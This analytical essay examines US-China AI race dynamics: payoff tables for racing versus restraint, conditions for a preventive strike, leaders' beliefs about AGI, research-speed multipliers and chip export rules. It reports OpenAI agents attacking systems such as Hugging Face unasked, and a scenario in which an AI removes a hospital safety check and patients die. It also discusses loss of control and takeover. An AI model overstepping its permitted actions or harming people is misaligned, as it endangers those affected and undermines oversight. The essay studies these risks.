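Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show how these doubts change a government's choice. The numbers only rank the outcomes by the government's preference and don't measure how much it prefers one to another.

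| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, with the advocates' payoffs | 4 | 2 |
| Race, with the revised payoffs | 3 | 1 |

The advocates' payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the rival does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because haste makes catastrophes such as war and loss of control more likely. They lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage may never come.

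They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but only narrowly. Racing now ties with holding back if the rival holds back, and is still better if the rival races. Mutual restraint would be firmly stable only if the payoff for racing while the rival holds back fell below 3. Much of their case therefore depends on the further claim that when one state holds back, its rival becomes much less likely to race.

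Advocates of racing can reply that an intelligence explosion would turn a small lead into a huge one. Aschenbrenner had argued that AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it within a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that better algorithms might avoid the diminishing returns to computing power. But they answer that a faster explosion also makes loss of control more likely, and that a state gains no advantage from an AI it doesn't control.

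That is a good reason for the leader not to race, but it would hardly reassure the laggard. IAPS observes that China would be no better off if a misaligned American AI took over than if the United States did. Both outcomes leave the laggard with nothing in the strike condition, so a Chinese government that feared both would have to include both in b. Doubts about American control of the AI could therefore make an attack more attractive.

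### Being able to dominate and choosing to

A state that could overpower its rivals might decide not to. The rivals fear that the holder of a decisive advantage would use it to destroy their sovereignty, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling". IAPS distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes its holder almost certain to get its way, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so while losing almost nothing. The United States might leave China alone if its advantage were only decisive, because a confrontation could draw resources away from the booming US economy and forfeit the gains from trade. American cities would also be at risk if some Chinese warheads had survived.

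Stronger states often stop short of using all their power. The United States was far stronger than the Taliban but left Afghanistan in 2021 with the Taliban back in control, because total victory wasn't worth what it would have taken. Control of the long-run future would be worth much more than victory in Afghanistan. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls it implausible that several groups could hold a decisive advantage at different times without using it to entrench their influence.

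In the strike condition, capability affects b and willingness affects t. Suppose the laggard thinks a victorious leader would leave it either the half of the future it would otherwise have had or nothing. If it gives the first outcome a 35% chance, its expected share is 0.175, which is the flip point for t. A laggard could therefore decide not to strike even if it thought the leader would probably leave it nothing.

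### Rivalry without a decisive advantage

If no decisive advantage is possible and both sides know it, b falls to zero, so a strike would bring a loss of c and no gain. Dominance also becomes unlikely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that losing the race would be much less frightening, because the other nations might catch up in time and the winner could not dominate them, at least if they acted together.

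A smaller advantage could still shift the balance of power. Under Powell's condition, if AI raised the leader's chance of winning a war by ten percentage points, the laggard would have reason to attack only if the war destroyed less than about 9% of what was in dispute. A war between nuclear powers could easily destroy more than that.

Crises between nuclear powers would remain dangerous. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side may win if it cares more. Such a crisis could arise over Taiwan with or without superintelligence. AI might make it more likely by improving China's ability to hit American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion.

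Partial progress towards a disarming strike could also make a crisis worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan says AI that reliably found submarines could make a state less confident that it could retaliate. Fearon thinks a planned first strike would still be unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to shoot first.

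## Whether American and Chinese leaders think AGI is decisive

Governments have to choose between racing, striking and bargaining before anyone knows whether superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, so they act on what they expect. A lagging power that dismisses superintelligence does not strike, even if its rival is about to become dominant. The leading power does not race if it dismisses superintelligence, although its companies may keep building it for profit.

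The table below supposes that the advantage is real and shows what is likely to follow from each pair of beliefs.

| | Chinese leaders doubt it | Chinese leaders believe in it |
|---|---|---|
| American leaders doubt it | Commercial competition, in which companies may build superintelligence with little oversight | China hurries to catch up, and may strike if it expects Washington to change its mind |
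| American leaders believe in it | The United States races unopposed, which favours dominance | War, a deal or dominance, depending on the other assumptions |

A deal appears in only one cell, because a government that considers AI an ordinary technology won't accept painful limits on it. Doubt that AGI is decisive therefore removes the main motive for both war and a deal.

### How much conviction a war needs

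People who call AI decisive can mean very different things by it:

- The economic belief is that AI will make countries richer, and that the countries that use it best will gain the most.
- The military belief is that AI gives an edge in weapons, intelligence or hacking, as radar and stealth aircraft did.
- The winner-takes-all belief is that whoever gets superintelligence first gains a decisive strategic advantage.

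Only the winner-takes-all belief raises b, the laggard's estimate of the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. A government can be certain that AI matters for its economy and army and still put b close to zero.

In the baseline case of the strike condition, the laggard attacks once b exceeds one third. A Chinese leader could therefore believe that American dominance probably won't happen and still be above the threshold. But one third is a high probability to assign to something nobody has seen. It depends on how likely the United States is to get superintelligence first and how likely that is to be decisive. If Chinese leaders put the first chance at 70%, they would have to put the second at nearly 50% to reach the threshold. If they put the second at only 20%, b would be 14% and they would hold back.

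The flip point also depends on the other assumptions. If Chinese leaders thought a strike had a 40% chance of working instead of 60%, they would attack only if b exceeded one half. If striking did them twice as much harm as in the baseline, b would have to exceed two thirds.

### What American leaders say

In September 2026 Donald Trump posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on Truth Social. Taken literally, this is the winner-takes-all belief. But he was also telling Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose", by which he meant data centres, according to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026). He has argued that communities that resist data centres will miss out on jobs and investment. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that at the end of the month he said AI would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. That is a very strong form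 of the economic belief, but it doesn't imply a single winner, since more than one country gained from the Industrial Revolution.

Trump has also said that winning would help address the risks of AI, and that he worried about ceding America's edge over China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) quotes him dismissing warnings about those risks as "things that won't happen".

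Trump's opposition to international rules is harder to interpret. In early October, days after a summit with Xi Jinping, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He might take this position because he thinks the first superintelligence would rule the world, or simply because he dislikes international regulation.

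Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was more specific in November, when he said American labs need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the military belief. Bessent presents the lead as protection against a particular harm and doesn't mention overpowering China.

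The US administration's stated aim is "global AI dominance", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, and its 2025 action plan is titled *Winning the Race*. But dominance may just mean selling most of the world's chips and cloud services. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its present advantages and stay on top in both technology and geopolitics. The firm considers this belief hubris. The plainest official expression of the winner-takes-all belief came in 2024, when a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

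### What the United States does

Statements like these are easy to make, so they are consistent with almost any belief. Actions that are expensive or lose a government votes or allies are better evidence, because a government is less likely to take them for show.

Trump is taking a political risk by supporting data centres. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of Americans opposed a new data centre in their community, as did 54% of Republicans, and he was defending data centres weeks before midterm elections. This shows that he values AI highly, but a president who expected only jobs and growth from it might take the same risk.

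Chip policy is better evidence of what leaders believe, because the three beliefs imply different policies. Someone with only the economic belief would sell chips to any paying customer, while someone with the winner-takes-all belief would sell China none. Washington has taken a middle course, letting China buy Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, under licence, but nothing better. Rendall and colleagues conclude from its repeated loosening of the controls that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. In mid-November 2026, however, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. This came amid spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, so it may not reflect a new belief about AI.

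Lax security also suggests that American leaders don't think AGI is decisive. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States guarded its nuclear secrets far more closely than it guards AI. They add that the government dismissed most of the federal employees who worked on AI during its cost-cutting drive in early 2025. On the day in September when Trump signed his AI accord with the industry, the press also reported on Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public. A government convinced that one of its companies would soon have the means to rule the world would probably not let that company go public.

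The accord is weaker evidence than the chip sales. Six companies signed one page of commitments that Trump called "morally binding", and the government left them to police themselves. This might mean that he doesn't take superintelligence seriously. It might also mean that he wants to win and thinks regulation would slow the companies down, though that wouldn't explain selling chips to China.

Overall, American conduct fits the economic and military beliefs much better than the winner-takes-all belief. But for the strike condition, Washington's view of that last belief matters less than Beijing's. American companies could reach superintelligence without much help from a sceptical government, and Chinese leaders might expect that government to stop being sceptical as soon as the companies succeeded.

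### The term "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The change is poor evidence that the government has embraced the idea behind the race scenarios, that AGI is decisive.

The new name, "super intelligence", covers all AI, including the chatbots people already use, not just systems that outperform the best humans at virtually everything. Trump explained the change by saying "it's not artificial, it's super" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). According to Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Politico called it an attempt to rebrand AI amid calls to rein in its development. The government adopted the name before defining it, and the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal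 definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

The renaming does show that the president thinks AI is impressive and wants the public to like it. In December he at least acknowledged danger, adding that AI might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful.

The White House said that Xi agreed to the term "super intelligence" at the September summit (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Even if he did, a guest can easily accept his host's favourite word, so his agreement is weak evidence of what he believes. The more practical problem is that an official who now hears "super intelligence" from the other side can't tell whether it means an office assistant or a system that could overturn the balance of power. A treaty limiting "super intelligence" would first have to define it.

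### Amodei's essay and its critics

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has expressed a belief closer to winner-takes-all than anything Bessent has said. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to slow down and gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

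Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If the lead were four months, American companies could spend four extra months on safety. The slowdown of a year or two that Amodei hopes for would therefore require China's agreement, unless the lead is at least a year.

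His reason is that Chinese projects that got ahead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. A reader in Beijing could apply the same argument to an American lead, which might let the United States dominate China. A Chinese leader who accepted this would have to raise b. Drones are the weakest example for the Chinese version of the argument, because China has far more of the factories and suppliers needed to make them, and hacking would be a better one.

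Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never shows how a lead in AI becomes military domination. One country might have the best model on a benchmark while the other has better robots, more factories using AI or stronger cyber defences. In his view, a specific gap matters if it lets one side do something the other can't counter and if it lasts beyond the next model release. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed American companies were nearing AGI.

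Other critics disagree with Amodei from opposite directions. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with Trump, while *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race. A slowdown might help preserve its lead, so Amodei's essay is not a disinterested guide to how much AI matters. However, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the proposal, although their companies compete with Anthropic.

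In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety without loosening export controls. Chinese leaders may find it hard to separate the offer to coordinate from the effort to keep them behind.

### Whether China is racing

Xi's public statements emphasize control and cooperation rather than victory. In July 2026 he called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. In November he urged China and the United States to work together against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He may well mean it, but shared rules would also slow down whoever is ahead, so a Chinese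 government that secretly believed the race was winner-takes-all would also have good reason to ask for them.

Chinese planning documents are more informative because ministries and local officials have to act on them. The State Council's "AI+" plan of 2025 aims to get AI agents, applications and devices into 70% of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2029. Rhodium finds these targets vague and hard to measure, but the priority is clear enough. China is acting on the economic belief by putting its effort into cheap models, close to the best, that factories, hospitals and offices can use, along with robots and the wireless networks to connect them.

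It could also reflect a judgement about power. If the Chinese government shared Fearon's doubts about turning brilliant designs into military power, it would have a low b and would invest in factories and robots rather than hurry towards superintelligence.

But China has not given up on the most advanced AI. Zhipu AI's founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July 2026 that the company was still committed to AGI, and Rhodium says that other Chinese labs such as DeepSeek share this mission. Their main complaint is a shortage of computing power. Bauschard cites some estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though sources define a data centre differently. Chinese companies have tried to make up the difference by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and training their models on the output of American ones.

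This shortage makes spending a poor measure of what Chinese leaders believe. If China spends less than the United States on advanced models, its leaders may doubt that these models are decisive, or they may be unable to buy the chips. Orders for the H200 are a partial test, because China is allowed to buy it. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. A government that expected the race to end in two years would buy every good chip it could get, while one that expected it to last decades might accept worse chips now to depend less on the United States later. But Chinese leaders may also fear that Washington would cut off the supply, and Bessent has an interest in portraying American policy as a success.

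Scholars disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors have almost entirely constructed and promoted the story of such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and gain from favourable policies. Rhodium gives more weight to the labs and says that China has not abandoned the frontier race. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

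Part of the disagreement is over what "racing" means. China is clearly competing hard to spread AI, make chips and sell both abroad. There is much less evidence that its government is trying to reach superintelligence first, and a company founder's conviction counts in the strike condition only if the Party leadership shares it. The evidence fits a value of b well below one third, but most of it concerns public behaviour, and leaders who thought AGI was decisive would have good reasons to hide that.

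China might also start racing because Americans insist that it already is. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes how this could happen. American restrictions lead China to seek self-reliance, Chinese progress then persuades Washington that it needs stronger restrictions, and each side comes to see acceleration as the only safe choice. Rendall and colleagues give the same warning. This process could begin without either government believing that the winner takes all.

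### Doubt and rogue AI

Political leaders' doubts that AGI is decisive may have made the world safer so far. Rendall and colleagues think complacency about superintelligence may reduce the risk of a preventive war but may also lead states to underestimate the danger of rogue AI.

The two effects go together because both dangers depend on AI becoming far more capable than people. A leader who doesn't believe this will happen sees no reason to fear a rival's AI or to check whether his own is under control. The companies keep building more capable systems regardless of what he believes.

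A leader may also believe that superintelligence would be a great prize but that warnings about losing control are invented. Such a leader has a reason to race and no reason to be careful. Trump has come close to this position, saying that winning would help to address the risks and that critics were describing things that won't happen. This combination is worse than doubting both the prize and the danger, because it makes an accident more likely and gives a rival who hears it more cause to fear being left behind.

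Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, and Bauschard accuses him of a related inconsistency: imagining the same systems as obedient tools of ordinary states when he discusses China. But in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei does mention the danger that Chinese projects could lose control of their AI, and then says that those projects could dominate democracies even if they kept control. Bauschard's criticism applies better to people who talk only about winning.

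Leaders could avoid both dangers if they took seriously the risk of losing control of AI but doubted that superintelligence would let one state overpower the rest. They would then have a reason to cooperate on safety and little reason to strike. Xi's public position is close to this, though his private one may differ.

### A sudden change of belief

Low conviction today gives limited reassurance, because one good piece of evidence could raise it a long way. Suppose Chinese leaders put b at 10%, or odds of one to nine. To reach one third, or odds of one to two, they would need evidence four and a half times as likely to appear if the United States was heading for a decisive advantage as if it was not. If they started at 20%, evidence twice as likely would be enough.

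A careful analyst would treat the official use of "super intelligence" as weak evidence, because Trump might have chosen the name for its sound whether or not anything decisive was coming. Proof that American AI was rapidly improving itself would be much stronger evidence. Amodei has now said publicly that AI's growing ability to build its successors is driving much faster progress. If Chinese leaders believe him, they will also take his appeal for a slowdown as a warning that the dangerous period has begun, but it will change little if they think he is advertising his company.

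Events in 2026 showed that governments can change their minds about AI quickly, though so far they have learned that it can be dangerous, not that the winner of the race takes everything. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, and OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face. According to Rhodium, these events pushed the White House, which had favoured leaving the industry alone, towards controlling access to powerful models. The firm also expected them to make Beijing more inclined to regulate again. Fear of chaos online was drawing the two governments towards common rules for releasing such models, but it was also strengthening American demands for tighter controls on China.

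Leaders' beliefs about AI may keep changing in jumps because institutions move more slowly than the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes institutions as very slow and notes that AI could hardly program at all four years ago but now does most of the programming at the big AI developers. Leaders who ignore such changes for years may have to adjust to them all at once.

The outcome could depend on when each government becomes convinced that AGI is decisive. If both became convinced early, they would have years to negotiate and to test whether inspections worked. If Chinese leaders became convinced when the United States was a few months from superintelligence, they might have time only to attack or give in. If they became convinced after the United States had hardened or hidden its systems, a strike might no longer be worth attempting. The United States would then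 be likely to dominate, provided it still controlled its AI.

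## How large the lead is and how fast it grows

If China is two months behind the United States in AI, its best systems are about as good as the American ones were two months ago. That gap in capability may be trivial or enormous, depending on how fast American research moved in those two months.

### Multiplying the lead by the speed

The lead can be measured in "normal months", each being the progress researchers would make in a month without AI to speed them up. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain, the fictional American company, does research 25 times faster with AI in August 2027. DeepCent, its Chinese rival, does research ten times faster with AI and is two months behind. At OpenBrain's pace, that two-month lead equals 2 × 25 = 50 normal months, or just over four years. Each month at these speeds, OpenBrain adds 25 normal months of progress and DeepCent adds ten, so the gap widens by 15.

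Fifty normal months is an upper limit, because OpenBrain had not been working at full speed for the whole two months. If it had sped up steadily from ten to 25 times the normal pace, the gap would be 35 normal months.

The multiplier also covers only algorithms, the methods for building and training AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that about half of past progress came from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its normal rate, OpenBrain progresses overall at (25 + 1) ÷ 2 = 13 times the normal pace and DeepCent at 5.5 times. The two-month lead then equals 26 months of progress at the normal pace.

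DeepCent would need much longer than two months to reach OpenBrain's present level. Working at ten times the normal pace, it would take five months to cover 50 normal months of progress. (The overall figures give nearly the same result, 4.7 months.) In the earlier example, the leader needed 12 months to prepare a disarming attack and the laggard needed nine to prepare a defence, so the leader won outright if the lag exceeded three months. A five-month lag therefore means dominance, which a two-month lag would not. For both powers to survive, DeepCent would have to work at about 17 times the normal pace.

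The table applies the same two-month lead to other research speeds.

| Case | American speed | Chinese speed | Gap now, in normal months | Change per month | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 50 | +15 | 140 |
| Fast takeoff, equal speeds | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Slow takeoff, no Chinese speed-up | 2 | 1 | 4 | +1 | 10 |
| Slow takeoff, equal speeds | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

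If both companies progress at the same speed, DeepCent always reaches OpenBrain's present level two months later, so OpenBrain never gets the three-month lead it needs to win outright. In a slow takeoff, the gap starts small. Even if Chinese researchers got no help from AI, the gap would take nearly four years to grow to 50 months of research at normal speed. Weapons research would also be slower. If preparing the attack and the defence each took ten times as long, the leader would need a lead of more than 30 months to win outright, and a two-month lead would hardly matter.

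### What sets the speed of research

AI companies need computing power both to run AI researchers and to test those researchers' ideas. In August of the scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power, all American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. China partly makes up for this by pooling almost all its chips under DeepCent, while the American chips are split among competitors. The White House has a plan to end that split, in which it could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to give the other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share would rise to 50%, giving it five times DeepCent's computing power instead of twice.

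More AI workers speed up research less than one might expect. By March 2027, OpenBrain's AI workforce is equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast as a person, yet algorithms improve only four times as fast as normal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that helps explain this. If labour and experiments matter equally, then

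speed = √(labour × experiments),

where each quantity is measured relative to its normal level. With no more experiments than before, doubling the speed takes four times as much labour, and a 25-fold speed-up takes 625 times as much. A company with half as many chips can run half as many AI researchers and half as many experiments, so it works at half the speed. That is roughly what the scenario assumes about DeepCent.

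Better algorithms also speed up progress, because a company with better methods can run more AI researchers, and more capable ones, on the same chips. But methods spread more easily than chips, through publication, hiring or theft, so an advantage in computing power is likely to last longer than one in algorithms.

Diminishing returns make a big lead hard to open, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued, and they also make fast progress hard to sustain. Each improvement takes more work to find than the last. Cotra points out that a company therefore has to keep adding labour to maintain a faster pace, unless its computing power also grows faster.

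### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The lead looks much smaller by other measures. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October, the lowest on record. The outlook for China was worse by late November, when Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature chips and a crackdown on distillation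 (training a model on another model's output).

A lead of a few per cent can also be a lead of several months. On Epoch's index, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. A model that scored 150 and led by 3% would be 4.5 points ahead, or about four months of progress at that rate. Stanford's percentages come from a different scale and can't be converted to months like this, but they don't show that China has closed the gap in months.

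Even a gap in months depends on how it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so the laggard's model rarely scores the same as any of the leader's. An analyst has to compare it with the leader's model that scores just above it, the one just below, or a smooth line through them all. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include many of China's best, have been four months or eight points behind the best closed ones. But at 14 points a year, eight points is almost seven months.

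Four to nine months is therefore a fair range for the lead in released models. The leading companies also have unreleased models, so the lead that matters for the race may be longer or shorter.

### How fast research is going

The best public evidence on research speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

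METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's improvement of its models had sped up 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

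A seven-month lead at twice the normal speed equals about 14 months of normal progress, or about ten if the American frontier as a whole is moving at only 1.4 times the normal speed. Because METR measured overall progress, the comparable figure for *AI 2027* is 26 months rather than 50. The real lead is therefore more than three times as long as OpenBrain's in calendar time, but only about half as large in progress.

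The gap would reach 26 months of progress at normal speed within a year if Chinese researchers got no speed-up from AI, or in two years if they worked at 1.5 times the normal speed. They probably get some speed-up, since their models are only months behind.

### Computing power and the November chip rule

The scenario's shares of 20%, 70% and 10% are forecasts from April 2025, not measurements. Estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China are a poor measure of computing power, because one large site can hold more chips than hundreds of small ones. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, so even a perfect count of the chips in China would understate what they can use.

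The American chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this renting. The Commerce Department's export control bureau said the rule should stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips to China (BIS, 2026).

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting advanced American chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far too few to train a leading model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several linked sites. Data centres already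 above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because buyers there might pass the chips on, though many shipments to American companies are exempt. The same rule also removed most of a Biden-era regulation, including its export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI.

The rule slows Chinese companies' work on new models but doesn't affect the ones they have already built, so the gap could widen in 2027 even if it looks unchanged today. How much it widens will depend on how many licences Washington grants and how well it enforces the rule. A chip shortage will also hurt companies more as AI takes over research, because those with fewer chips will be able to run fewer AI researchers.

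### Tiny, moderate and overwhelming leads

A tiny lead gives nobody time to be careful. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up to *AI 2027*, three American companies are closely matched. One of them, NeuroMorph, finds that its AI removed a safety check from hospital software even though it knew patients might get overdoses, and four patients died. NeuroMorph retrains the AI but can't rule out that it is still misaligned in ways that are harder to detect. The company starts using the new version internally anyway, because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

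When two states are nearly level, the one behind has little reason to attack while it still hopes to win. But neither can pause without risking defeat in the race, and the pressure to keep going makes loss of control over AI more likely.

A moderate lead is the most likely to cause a war, because the laggard expects to lose but can still do something about it. *AI 2027* puts China in this position in August 2027. Its leaders seek an arms-control treaty, but American diplomats aren't interested. Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC still produces more than 80% of America's AI chips. The White House, meanwhile, has asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres if America's lead is threatened.

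If the lead is overwhelming, the race may be over before the laggard can act. Suppose the leader still needs to do research that would take 120 months at normal speed to develop decisive weapons, and the laggard's government needs six months to recognise the danger and prepare an attack. At twice the normal speed, the research would take five years and the laggard would have time to attack, but at more than 20 times the normal speed, the leader would finish first. If half the research were already done when those six months began, the threshold would fall to ten times. Planning in advance could cut the laggard's response time to two months, which would raise the threshold to 60 times if all the research were still to be done.

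Narrowing or widening a moderate lead can therefore make an attack less likely, but narrowing it prolongs the race and widening it favours dominance. A country that starts slightly ahead and tries to become unbeatable must pass through the range in which its rival has most reason to attack. Chip controls could push the United States and China into that range. In late 2026 the American lead is fairly long in months, but progress is only about twice its normal speed, so China doesn't yet face a deadline.

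### Whether research will keep speeding up

All the fast cases require the multiplier to rise from about two to ten or more. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, summarises a workshop where experts considered two opposing views. One is that AI companies are on their way to fully automated research and a rapid acceleration, and the other is that AI is just the latest software that researchers use.

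The case for a fast takeoff is that better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on its Anthropic assessment, argues that doubling the overall pace of progress means speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much labour if algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for diminishing returns, she estimates that researchers are sped up roughly 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic employees informally report. Better AI should raise that figure further. If the acceleration compounds in this way, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

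Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The real pace is also ahead of the one in *AI 2027*, which has overall progress doubling in March 2027, five months after the period METR assessed.

Sceptics can answer that a doubling is much easier than a 25-fold speed-up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025), AI's effect on research speed depends on what share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process. In the strictest case, where every task is essential, AI that did half the work instantly would make research only twice as fast. To reach 25 times, no more than 4% of the original work could remain at human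 speed.

AI still does badly at some work that is hard to avoid in research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on code and mathematics by having a computer check the answers, but a computer can't check the choice of a research direction this way, because it may take months to prove right or wrong.

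Large gains in output don't show how much AI speeds up the work either. Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase in the code it produced, and in July METR (2026) published Thomas Kwa's analysis of this figure. AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast, with researchers spending most of the time they saved on other bottlenecks, or it might have sped up coding much less, with researchers writing more code because extra code was so useful. Kwa's colleagues disagreed with some of his assumptions.

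*AI 2027* already allows for a shortage of experiments. By September 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed. That is equivalent to 15 million people, about 5,000 times the 3,000-person company the scenario uses for comparison. Cotra's formula takes the square root of that ratio, which gives a multiplier of about 70, while the scenario assumes 50. By that formula, a shortage of experiments alone would not rule out the scenario's pace. A lasting weakness in judgement could, but METR tested public models, and companies' unreleased models may be better.

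The type of bottleneck also affects who benefits. If a shortage of experiments limits research, the country with more chips keeps pulling ahead, even in a slower takeoff, and chip controls have a large effect. If a shortage of human judgement limits research, extra chips help less, and China could keep up by employing more good researchers.

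## What each side can see of the other's progress

METR's staff needed 11 weeks with internal data to estimate how fast one American company's research was progressing. Chinese officials have to make the same kind of estimate from outside, and American officials have to do it for China. If the country that is behind knows too little about its rival's progress, it may miss its chance to strike, or may attack because of a false alarm. It also can't safely sign an agreement it can't verify.

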